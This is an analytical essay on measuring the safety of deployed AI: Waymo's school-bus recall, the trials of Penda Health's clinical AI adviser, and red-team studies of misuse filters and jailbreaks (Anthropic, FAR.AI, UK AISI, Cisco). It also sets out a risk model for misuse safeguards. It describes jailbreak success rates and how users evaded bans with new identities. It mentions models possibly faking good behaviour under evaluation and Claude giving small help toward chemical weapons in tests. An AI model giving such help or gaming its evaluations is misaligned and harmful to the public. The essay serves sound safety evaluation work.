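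Testing before the release evidently missed this combination of an old feature and a new prediction method. The early part of the rollout missed it too, perhaps because the smaller number of cars encountered too few school buses. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the new version had reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. In December Waymo formally recalled the software on 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

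This problem could not have appeared in the crash table, because nobody crashed. Buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras that record passing cars. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for the regulator's investigation.

The update didn't end the violations. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen in Austin, including at least four after the update. Waymo refused the school district's request to stop driving while school buses were running. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met with the district in December to discuss collecting data on different light patterns, which suggests that Waymo's existing data had gaps.

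At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped correctly on 12 January and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers. A test of the driving software alone would have missed this failure, because it also depended on the worker's answer.

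In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the fix. This is worrying, but the fix may still have helped, because the fault had been active for only about two months before it and the period afterward was much longer. To judge the fix, the regulator would have to compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) relays Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

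Waymo also says that it handles school buses better than human drivers, and that human drivers used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in the Austin district. The comparison may be right, but human drivers also meet far more buses, so checking it requires violation rates per encounter.

### An AI adviser in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to OpenAI's model GPT-4o as they work, but the officers make every decision. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one requires the officer to read a warning before continuing.

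Penda had first audited an earlier version on 100 random cases. One had too little documentation to judge, and none of the other 99 outputs was unsafe. By the 3/n rule, up to about 3% of outputs could still be unsafe.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda then randomly gave half of the officers in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. Errors this common are easy to count, so the study didn't need millions of visits.

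It is less clear whether patients' health improved. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

The doctors judged only written notes, and the tool prompts officers to write fuller ones. Part of the improvement may therefore be better record-keeping, although the reductions in wrong diagnoses and unsuitable medicines suggest that care improved too. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and chose the doctors. GPT-4.1's grades showed larger improvements than the doctors' grades did, so the choice of grader mattered here too.

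A later randomised trial measured patients' health directly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that 9,691 patients saw 103 officers, 52 of whom had AI assistance, between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. ReachMD gives failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says the tool was safe and improved decisions but made no significant difference to short-term outcomes.

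The trial was too small to show whether the tool reduced treatment failures. If the two groups were about the same size, the results fit anything from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more, and the true range is wider because patients of the same officer have similar results. If the tool cut failures by 16%, researchers would need about 28,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. As with the heart drugs in CAST, success on an intermediate measure doesn't show that patients do better.

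*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study in 16 Kenyan clinics where an AI adviser made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians acted on 59% of these recommendations at least partly, though follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. An audit of 99 cases from Penda's earlier version found no unsafe advice. If that version had given unsafe advice in 7.8% of cases, an audit of that size would have had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none, so the tools, the cases or the definitions of harm must have differed.

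### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

Penda set the thresholds between its green, yellow and red alerts largely by trial and error. If a threshold was too low, officers began to ignore the alerts. In 2022, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed conformal risk control, a way to set such a threshold so that the expected error rate stays below a chosen level, without looking inside the model.

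Suppose a tool gives each patient a risk score, sends everyone at or above a threshold to a doctor and clears the rest. A miss is a patient with a serious illness whom the tool clears. Lowering the threshold sends more patients to the doctor and can only reduce the number of misses. The developer takes n held-out cases with known answers and picks the highest threshold for which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

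where α is the highest acceptable expected miss rate. With 999 held-out cases and α = 1%, the developer can allow nine misses. If a threshold of 0.20 gives 14 misses, 0.15 gives nine and 0.10 gives four, the answer is 0.15.

The method assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning every ordering of the cases is equally likely. A new patient is then equally likely to be any of the 1,000. If the threshold misses at most ten of them, the chance that it misses the new one is at most 1%. The developer doesn't yet know the right answer for the new patient, so the formula counts that patient as a miss.

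The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out cases, so an unlucky set can produce a worse threshold. If the tool missed nine of 999 cases at a threshold fixed beforehand, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1.6%, at 95% confidence. The 1% target is also a share of all patients, so if only 2% are seriously ill, the tool could miss half of them and still meet it. To limit the share of ill patients the tool misses, the developer has to apply the method to ill patients alone, which takes many more cases.

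Exchangeability fails if the clinic starts to see different patients or if the tool changes how officers work. During the Penda study, the share of AI-group visits whose first output was red fell from 45% to 35% as officers learned to avoid the warnings. Notes from the start of the study were therefore not exchangeable with notes from the end. A developer can recalibrate on recent cases, but the guarantee doesn't cover later changes.

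### Checking both cases against the four conditions

Sampling can show whether Waymo meets its target for injuries, but whether it meets its target for deaths remains unsettled. At Penda, researchers can measure clinical errors by reviewing a few thousand visits, but to measure treatment failures they would need a larger trial than any reported there.

Injury crashes are easy to see, and the law requires Waymo to report them. School-bus violations are easier to miss, because someone has to film the car or find the event in its records. Errors at Penda are found only if a qualified person reviews the visit, and even then the reviewer can miss a symptom that the officer never wrote down.

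Neither case is fully low-stakes, because a death can't be undone. But a single crash or wrong prescription usually harms few people, and both organisations can change every copy of their software. Waymo's eight weeks were acceptable for a fault that injured nobody, but would be much too long for one that made cars hit children.

Waymo restricts where its cars drive, which keeps their inputs close to the tested ones, and it needs new evidence when it enters a new city or changes its software. Penda's two studies took place in its own clinics, with its own guidelines in the prompt and managers coaching officers to use the tool. A clinic that installed only the software could get worse results. In the first month, before the coaching, officers with the tool left only slightly fewer red warnings unresolved than officers without it.

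Neither system has an attacker working against it in ordinary use, although somebody could hack a car. Pressure from the people running the system is harder to rule out. Penda ranked its officers by how many visits they left with an unresolved red warning, and an officer could lower that number by treating patients better or by writing notes that cleared the warning. A lower number therefore doesn't prove that care improved, but the 14-day treatment failures measured in the later trial are much harder to reduce by rewriting notes.

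## How red teams measure misuse filters

Waymo could measure safety in crashes per mile because hardly anyone was trying to make its cars crash. People try to get past misuse filters, so how often a filter fails depends on who attacks it and how hard they try. Red teams therefore measure how much work it takes to get past one.

### What a filter does and how it goes wrong

A misuse filter is a program that checks the messages between a user and an AI model. It takes the user's request, the model's answer or both, and scores how likely the text is to give dangerous help. If the score passes a threshold, the filter blocks the exchange, sometimes in the middle of an answer.

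*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built such filters. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many examples of each kind, and the researchers trained one filter on requests and another on answers. The constitution specifies what the filters should block, but not which features of a text the trained filters respond to.

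A misuse filter, like a spam filter, can miss what it should block or block what it should allow. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but increases wrongful refusals. Scale Labs therefore gives each model on its FORTRESS leaderboard two scores, one for harmful answers and one for refusals of harmless requests.

Wrongful refusals are fairly easy to measure. Almost all ordinary requests are harmless, so a developer can run the filter on real traffic and count the requests it flags. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's newer filter silently alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of requests. The 2025 filters had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, nearly eight times as much.

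The average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused. A filter against biological weapons will rarely block someone asking for a cooking recipe but may often block a biologist. Digital Trends, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

Misses are much harder to measure, because ordinary traffic contains few attacks and the filter doesn't flag the ones that succeed. To measure misses, someone has to attack the filter on purpose.

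### Why an attacker's success has no fixed probability

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested leading models with attacks that combined known techniques. A program chose the combinations at random for 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose them for another 500. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports how many were universal jailbreaks, meaning single attacks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Both sets of attacks drew on the same techniques and targeted the same models, so the expert's judgement accounts for most of the difference.

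An attack's success also depends on the attacker's time and tools, and what others have already published. Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it to developers. Some known attacks may therefore keep working longer than they should.

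Another reason the share of attacks a filter blocks is a poor measure is that a blocked attacker can try again. If a filter blocks 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

A more useful measure is the effort an attacker needs for a first success. If an attacker had the same chance λ of succeeding in every hour of work, the chance of a success within t hours would be

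1 − e^(−λt)

and the average wait would be 1/λ hours. With λ at 1 in 100, ten hours of work would succeed about 10% of the time. But λ is much higher for an expert than for a beginner, and it can jump for everyone on the day somebody publishes a working attack. A measurement of effort is therefore informative only if it comes with a description of the attackers, their tools and the date. Working out how much harm a given amount of effort prevents is a further step.

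### Anthropic's first filters

For their main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded a Claude model. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimated from usage logs that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours, and were 90% confident that the total was over 3,200.

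Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with similar detail to that model's. If success were equally likely in every hour, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit at about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of this kind of work.

One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak came from a bug in the software around the filter. The bug let some text reach the user after the filter had flagged it. A study of the filter alone would not have found the bug, which is a good reason to test the whole system.

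The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. The researchers then trained a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. With this version, the model refused over 95% of automatically generated attacks of kinds not used in training, compared with 14% without filters. The two best-known results of this work, the thousands of hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak and the low refusal rate, therefore come from different versions of the filters.

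Anthropic later ran a public challenge, in which a participant found a universal jailbreak. This is consistent with the earlier result, since new participants bring new skills and ideas, but it shows that one group's failure to find a jailbreak is weak evidence that the next group will fail.

### Four filters and 21 break-ins

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, compared four filter designs. The first follows the 2025 approach, with separate filters for requests and answers. The second is a single filter that evaluates each answer together with the request. The third adds a first stage that uses little compute to check every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. The fourth, which Anthropic calls production-grade, also has two stages but uses signals from inside the guarded model.

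The attackers had eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk finding if it got answers to at least six of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table gives the number of findings and a 95% range for each rate.

| Filter | High-risk findings | Queries by attackers | Findings per thousand queries | 95% range | Refusals on real traffic |
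|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Single filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

The ranges are calculated from the counts with the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady rate. If a test produces μ findings on average, the chance of exactly k findings is

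e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

For the production-grade filter, k is 1. If the average were 5.57 findings, a test would turn up one or none only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.025, a test would turn up one or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by 198 gives the range per thousand queries.

The paper ranks the production-grade filter first, with a rate less than a third of the oldest design's. But all four ranges overlap. That doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare these two filters directly. If they were equally hard to break, their 14 findings would tend to divide in proportion to the number of queries against each, and the production-grade filter would still have one or none about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, the researchers would need about a million queries against each filter.

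There is somewhat better evidence that the oldest design is weaker than the three newer ones taken together. The oldest one received 41% of the queries and had 13 of the 21 findings. If all four filters were equally good, it would have 13 or more only about 4% or 5% of the time. This is still suggestive at best, because the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

These figures understate the real uncertainty because the queries weren't independent. One person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and a good idea can lead to several findings. The test conditions also changed for the last two filters. The researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed the attackers the old questions with their scoring rules. The larger reward and extra guidance should have helped the attackers, which could hide an improvement in the filters.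 But the new questions might have been harder, which would make the filters look better than they were.

The paper also reports how long the successful attackers worked. The one high-risk finding against the production-grade filter took a self-reported 30 hours, which the paper notes is longer than the fastest finding against any other filter. That comparison favours filters with few findings, because the shortest of 13 times will usually be shorter than a single time even if all the filters are equally hard to break.

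The 30-hour figure also excludes everyone who failed. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this filter in total, enough for about 58 people to work 30 hours each. A person with 30 hours to spend on it had far less than an even chance of success.

A footnote in the paper shows how much the choice of attackers matters. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack on the third filter that got answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no comparable attempt on the fourth filter, so the lack of universal jailbreaks found for it is evidence only of how well it resists attackers like those in the bounty programme.

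The production-grade filter needs only 3.5% as much computing as the oldest design, and nothing in the tests suggests that it is easier to break. The saving is useful because developers may never deploy a filter that costs too much to run.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests on models released up to October 2025. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

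The effort red teams needed varied widely. The report compares two models released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second required a new attack and took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

This is good evidence that safeguards can become harder to break, but weak evidence about how much harder. Each figure is the time one team took to succeed once. If those times varied as much as the waits between random events do, a 42-fold difference would be compatible with any true ratio from about 1.1 to 1,600. The two models also aren't typical. The institute found that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems. It also found that requests outside biology were often much easier to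 get answered, and that a few harmful requests needed no jailbreak.

FAR.AI measured effort as the cost in dollars of finding a universal attack, which Timm and colleagues defined as one that worked on at least 75% of the 72 test requests in one of five domains. The domains covered cyberattacks as well as weapons. Finding a universal attack by random search cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their method would have to spend more than $14,200 to find one, if one existed.

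The dollar amounts depend heavily on how the attacker works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. In the technical report, a second method gives $206 for an attacker who screens each attack cheaply before testing it fully, and $954 for one who skips the screening. The models rank in the same order under every method, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

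The $14,200 limit comes from applying the 3/n rule to a test with no successes and converting the result into dollars, so it depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. Half as many attacks on the same models, still with no success, would have given a limit about half as high.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack tested. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample of these combinations, up to 0.3% of them, or about 300,000, could be universal jailbreaks. The 500 expert attacks make a number that high less likely, but they were not a random sample.

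FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because they were too expensive to run at this scale. According to Timm and colleagues, these attacks can work particularly well against the most robust models. The two models with a clean record were therefore never tested against the attacks that may be most likely to break them, and FAR.AI's announcement of the leaderboard includes the caveat that a clean result doesn't certify safety. The year before, FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) had reported critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, two earlier models from the same companies.

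The automatic grader also undercounted successes. It missed 23.6% of those that human reviewers had confirmed, and 33% of those in biology. An attack on biology had to be scored as successful on 54 of 72 requests to count as universal. If the grader missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on every request would be scored as successful on only 48 on average, and would reach 54 less than one time in ten. The misses probably weren't random, since a strong attack produces fuller answers that are easier to recognise. Still, the grader may be part of the reason random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

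Timm and colleagues argue that these misses don't affect the comparison between models. The grader's miss rates were similar for Grok and Gemini. But nobody could measure the miss rate for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the 200 answers that people reviewed contained no real successes from those models.

### Why Cisco seemed to find the opposite

In the same month, Digital Trends relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation and obtained potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons. This seems to contradict FAR.AI's clean results for Claude and GPT, but the article gives no success rate and doesn't define success.

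Under a headline about biological weapons, The Next Web added that success rates had reached 88%. That number matches one in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report Cisco had published in May. In the report, it is the rate for one model, Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning switched off, across all kinds of content, including hate speech and profanity. Rates for the 15 models ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 11.16% and GPT-5.4 at 24.68%.

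Cisco's Conley and Chang counted each attack that achieved its aim, whereas FAR.AI required one attack to work on at least 75% of a set of requests. A technique that works 11% of the time would almost never pass FAR.AI's test, but someone who made ten independent attempts with it would have about a 69% chance of at least one success. A model can therefore look strong in one test and weak in the other without either result being wrong.

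Cisco's attackers could also change their approach during a conversation, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed. Cisco tested models without the content filters that a finished product may have, so its May report provides little evidence about filters like Anthropic's. Results also depended on model settings, as switching on reasoning cut the attackers' success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast from 88% to 43%.

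| Test | What counted as a success | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | One attack gets detailed answers to at least six of eight weapons questions | Bounty hunters, free to adapt | One success in 198,000 queries for the newest filter |
| UK AI Security Institute | One attack works across a range of harmful requests | The institute's experts, free to adapt | Every system broken, with 10 minutes or over 7 hours of work in the two cases compared |
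| Timm and colleagues | One attack works on at least 75% of requests in a domain | Fixed attacks, chosen at random or by an expert | None of 1,500 for two models, 249 and 448 for the others |
| Conley and Chang | One attack achieves its aim once, on any kind of content | Attacks that adapt during a conversation | 8% to 88% of attacks, depending on the model |

The stricter definition suits cases where a beginner needs reliable help with a long project, such as making a weapon, because they will need many answers and can't tell which are wrong. The looser definition suits cases where a single answer could cause harm.

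GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says that the industry has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. The research group wants developers to use shared benchmarks and report both how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how often the safeguards refuse harmless requests. It also wants a separate assessment for each way a company offers a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

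GovAI also asks developers to report how well a model performs once someone has bypassed its safeguards. Some jailbreaks make the answers much worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A test that counted only whether the model answered would score both as complete successes. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Developers can't rely on this loss of accuracy for protection, though, because the UK institute's jailbreaks reduced the models' accuracy only a little, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

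## From red-team effort to an estimate of misuse risk

To decide whether to release a model whose filter takes an expert seven hours to break, a developer also needs to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how long they would persist and how much damage a success would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these factors into one estimate of risk. The developer in the paper is hypothetical, so the numbers illustrate the method and don't describe a real model.

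### Measuring how much safeguards slow an attacker

The hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm without safeguards, so the developer can't argue, as DeepMind did about scheming, that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Instead, the developer argues that the assistant with safeguards adds less than a set amount of expected harm, measured for instance in deaths or dollars a year. The attackers are novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Their work counts as an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks on it.

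Experts first write harmful requests that cover each stage of an attack, in the proportions a real attacker would need. As with any holdout, the people who build the safeguards never see these requests. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the developer can use safer substitutes, but must then show that the safeguards respond to both kinds in the same way.

The red team then tries to get the model to answer the requests. Its members can word the requests however they like, take them in any order and use any resource that a novice could find or buy. They earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might want the safeguards to pass. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

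The result is a curve for each member, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each hour of work. This is more informative than the time to a first success. Someone who spends 40 hours on one request and a few minutes on each of the others has probably found a universal jailbreak, while someone who spends five hours on every request has to find a new jailbreak each time.

Account bans would slow the red team too, but its members would then spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. The developer therefore only tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time needed to get a new account to the time they spent. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the company's identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a new account takes 15 hours to get, and a member fulfils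 ten requests in 30 hours but would have been banned twice, the curve shows 60 hours for those ten requests.

The developer also retrains its filters every day on newly discovered attacks. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice can use only about three answers a day, but a red-teamer with a working attack could finish the whole set of requests before the next update. The developer therefore updates the filters during the test after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

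### Turning delay into risk

The next step is to estimate how much harm the delay prevents. For any version of the assistant,

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

or, in symbols,

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the damage per success. p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over those times.

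In this model, safeguards change only p(t). Suppose an attacker with an unguarded assistant would make Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards takes E(r) extra days for the first r requests. Then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The attacker can reach the same chance of success as before, but only later, and by then many attackers will have given up.

The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant and compares the difference with its threshold. The paper's formula for that baseline risk uses the success curve of the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake, so the example below uses the chance of success with no assistant, which the paper defines separately.

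All the numbers in this example are invented. There are 100 attempts a year, and each success does 10 units of harm. An attacker with an unguarded assistant would make one request a day. The safeguards add a day of work to each request, so the same work takes twice as long.

| Time the attacker spends | Share of attempts | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With a safeguarded assistant |
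|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 months | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 months | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.35% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Expected harm per year | | 3.5 units | 28 units | 7 units |

Two months with the safeguarded assistant are equivalent to one month with the unguarded one, so both give a 1% chance of success. The assistant adds 24.5 units of harm a year without safeguards and 3.5 with them. If the threshold is 5 units, the developer can release it only with safeguards.

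This conclusion is fragile. If the safeguards added only half a day to each request, the added harm would triple to 10.5 units, assuming that the chance of success rises in a straight line between the times in the table. A red team could discover that the delay is this short. The added harm would also exceed the threshold if there were more than 143 attempts a year instead of 100, but a red team can't measure the number of attempts.

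Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false, though a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. Srivastava points out that this number depends on the system and its controls, so an assistant known for weak safeguards might attract more attackers. The model also assumes that people persist for equally long with and without help, but an attacker who is making good progress with an assistant might well keep going for longer.

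### How quickly the developer must respond

Someone may find a universal jailbreak after the assistant's release. Clymer and colleagues simulate what would happen if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Attackers partway through an attempt keep their progress, then advance as fast as they would with an unguarded assistant. Because attempts take weeks or months, the risk rises gradually. In the simulation, it passes the threshold three months after the safeguards fail. The developer has promised to correct any such problem within one month of identifying it, by repairing the safeguards or restricting access, so it would act in time.

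This leaves two months to notice the problem, so the red team keeps working after release and looks for jailbreaks that others have published or put up for sale.

The three-month figure depends on the simulation's settings. In the invented example above, the same kind of calculation gives only about four days, because the attempts are short and the risk was already close to the threshold. After a month without working safeguards, the assistant would be adding harm at 15.5 units a year, about three times the threshold. If the developer then restored the safeguards, the lapse would still cause about 1.75 units of extra harm in total. Roughly 70% of that would come after the repair, from attackers who kept the progress they had made.

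The simulation also assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, and the risk model assumes that attackers gain little from asking more questions per day than planned. Clymer and colleagues expect novices to spend most of their time on other work between questions. That is plausible for a long project, but if someone could collect every answer they needed in one afternoon, a fix a month later would not stop them.

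### What the authors say the method can't do

Neither this method nor quick patching suits attacks that need only a few requests or a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave these attacks as an open problem.

It is also hard to apply when there are many routes to harm, as with malicious software, because no set of requests can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless uses. If attackers can't get help even with those, they probably can't get it with the others. This is reasonable, but the developer has to defend its choice of tasks with experiments or expert judgement.

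They call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Large attacks by lone novices are rare, so experts have few past cases from which to estimate the number of attempts or the damage. A developer can use pessimistic estimates throughout, but may then raise false alarms and needlessly restrict a useful product. The model is still useful because it shows which guesses the decision depends on. In the invented example, an expert who expects 300 attempts a year can see at once why they disagree with the developer.

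The argument also depends on the assistant behaving in use as it did in the test. The paper gives two reasons to expect this. The first is that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, though the evidence from 2026 on evaluation awareness makes that less convincing. The second, stronger reason is that a model is unlikely to have a hidden aim that it could advance by helping novices cause harm.

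### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards, but these may fail on the same inputs, as separately written programs can. Suppose a model has refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. Together they miss only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they all miss the same requests.

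Even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss can greatly increase their combined miss rate. Suppose that 1% of harmful requests use a disguise that defeats all three safeguards, and that the safeguards' other misses are independent. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, but together they miss about 1.07%, nearly eleven times the 0.1% expected if all misses were independent. An attacker who discovers the disguise can then use it every time, so the average miss rate doesn't reflect that attacker's chance of success.

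The best way to account for weaknesses that safeguards share is to test the safeguards together. In Clymer and colleagues' method, the red team attacks the refusal training and both filters at once, so its results include any shared weakness. A different team tests bans, and the developer adds the two teams' times together. The sum could overestimate the delay if one service sold attackers both a jailbreak and a supply of new accounts.

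Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they work in different ways. RAND (2026) argues that no single safeguard can prevent AI-assisted biological attacks, and recommends nine measures, from controlling access to AI tools to screening people who order biological materials. Clever wording might get a request past three filters, but it won't get a supplier to fill a suspicious order. RAND expects that restricting access to materials and information could stop a lone individual. A well-funded group is harder to stop, but may be more likely to give up if an attack becomes more expensive or if it expects to be caught.

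### How developers decide on a release

Google DeepMind's approach is similar in many ways but doesn't produce a numerical estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two arguments for releasing a model. A developer can show either that the model lacks dangerous abilities or, if it has them, that red teams have tested its safeguards well enough.

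Real attackers may put in far more effort than a red team, so Shah and colleagues give the red team extra advantages. For example, it might know exactly how the safeguards work, or attack a version that blocks fewer requests. They also want the red team to be separate from the people who build the safeguards, because a shared blind spot could make both miss the same weakness. These measures are sensible, but nobody knows how large an advantage makes up for a thousand times as many attackers.

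Shah and colleagues say that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues attempt to estimate that risk, using expert estimates where measurements are missing. Their result is uncertain, but a developer that measures only how hard its safeguards are to break still has to decide what level of difficulty is enough, and it may make the same guesses without writing them down.

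Anthropic also relied on safeguards in a recent release decision. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the evidence about its newer models' biological abilities had become too uncertain to support an assurance the company had given before. As a precaution, Anthropic released models such as Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards, which restrict many biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The company gives this uncertainty as its reason, not a calculation that the remaining risk is below a threshold.

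A published finding of low risk may not cover misuse. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that, in some tests where Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer, the models were more open to harmful misuse and knowingly gave small amounts of help with efforts towards chemical weapons. Anthropic judged the risk low but not negligible, though its assessment mainly concerned harm that models might do without malicious instructions from people. Showing whether the risk from misuse was acceptable would require a separate estimate.

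Developers also have a financial interest in their estimates of misuse risk. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers can break these rules without doing anything dangerous, so the figure doesn't measure dangerous misuse. But it suggests that a developer's risk estimates, like its red team, need some independence from the people who profit from a release.

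### What users did after Anthropic blocked them

Anthropic's misuse report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how novices behave, but they show how people with a strong reason to use a model respond when safeguards get in their way.

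In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform from accounts under new identities. The platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

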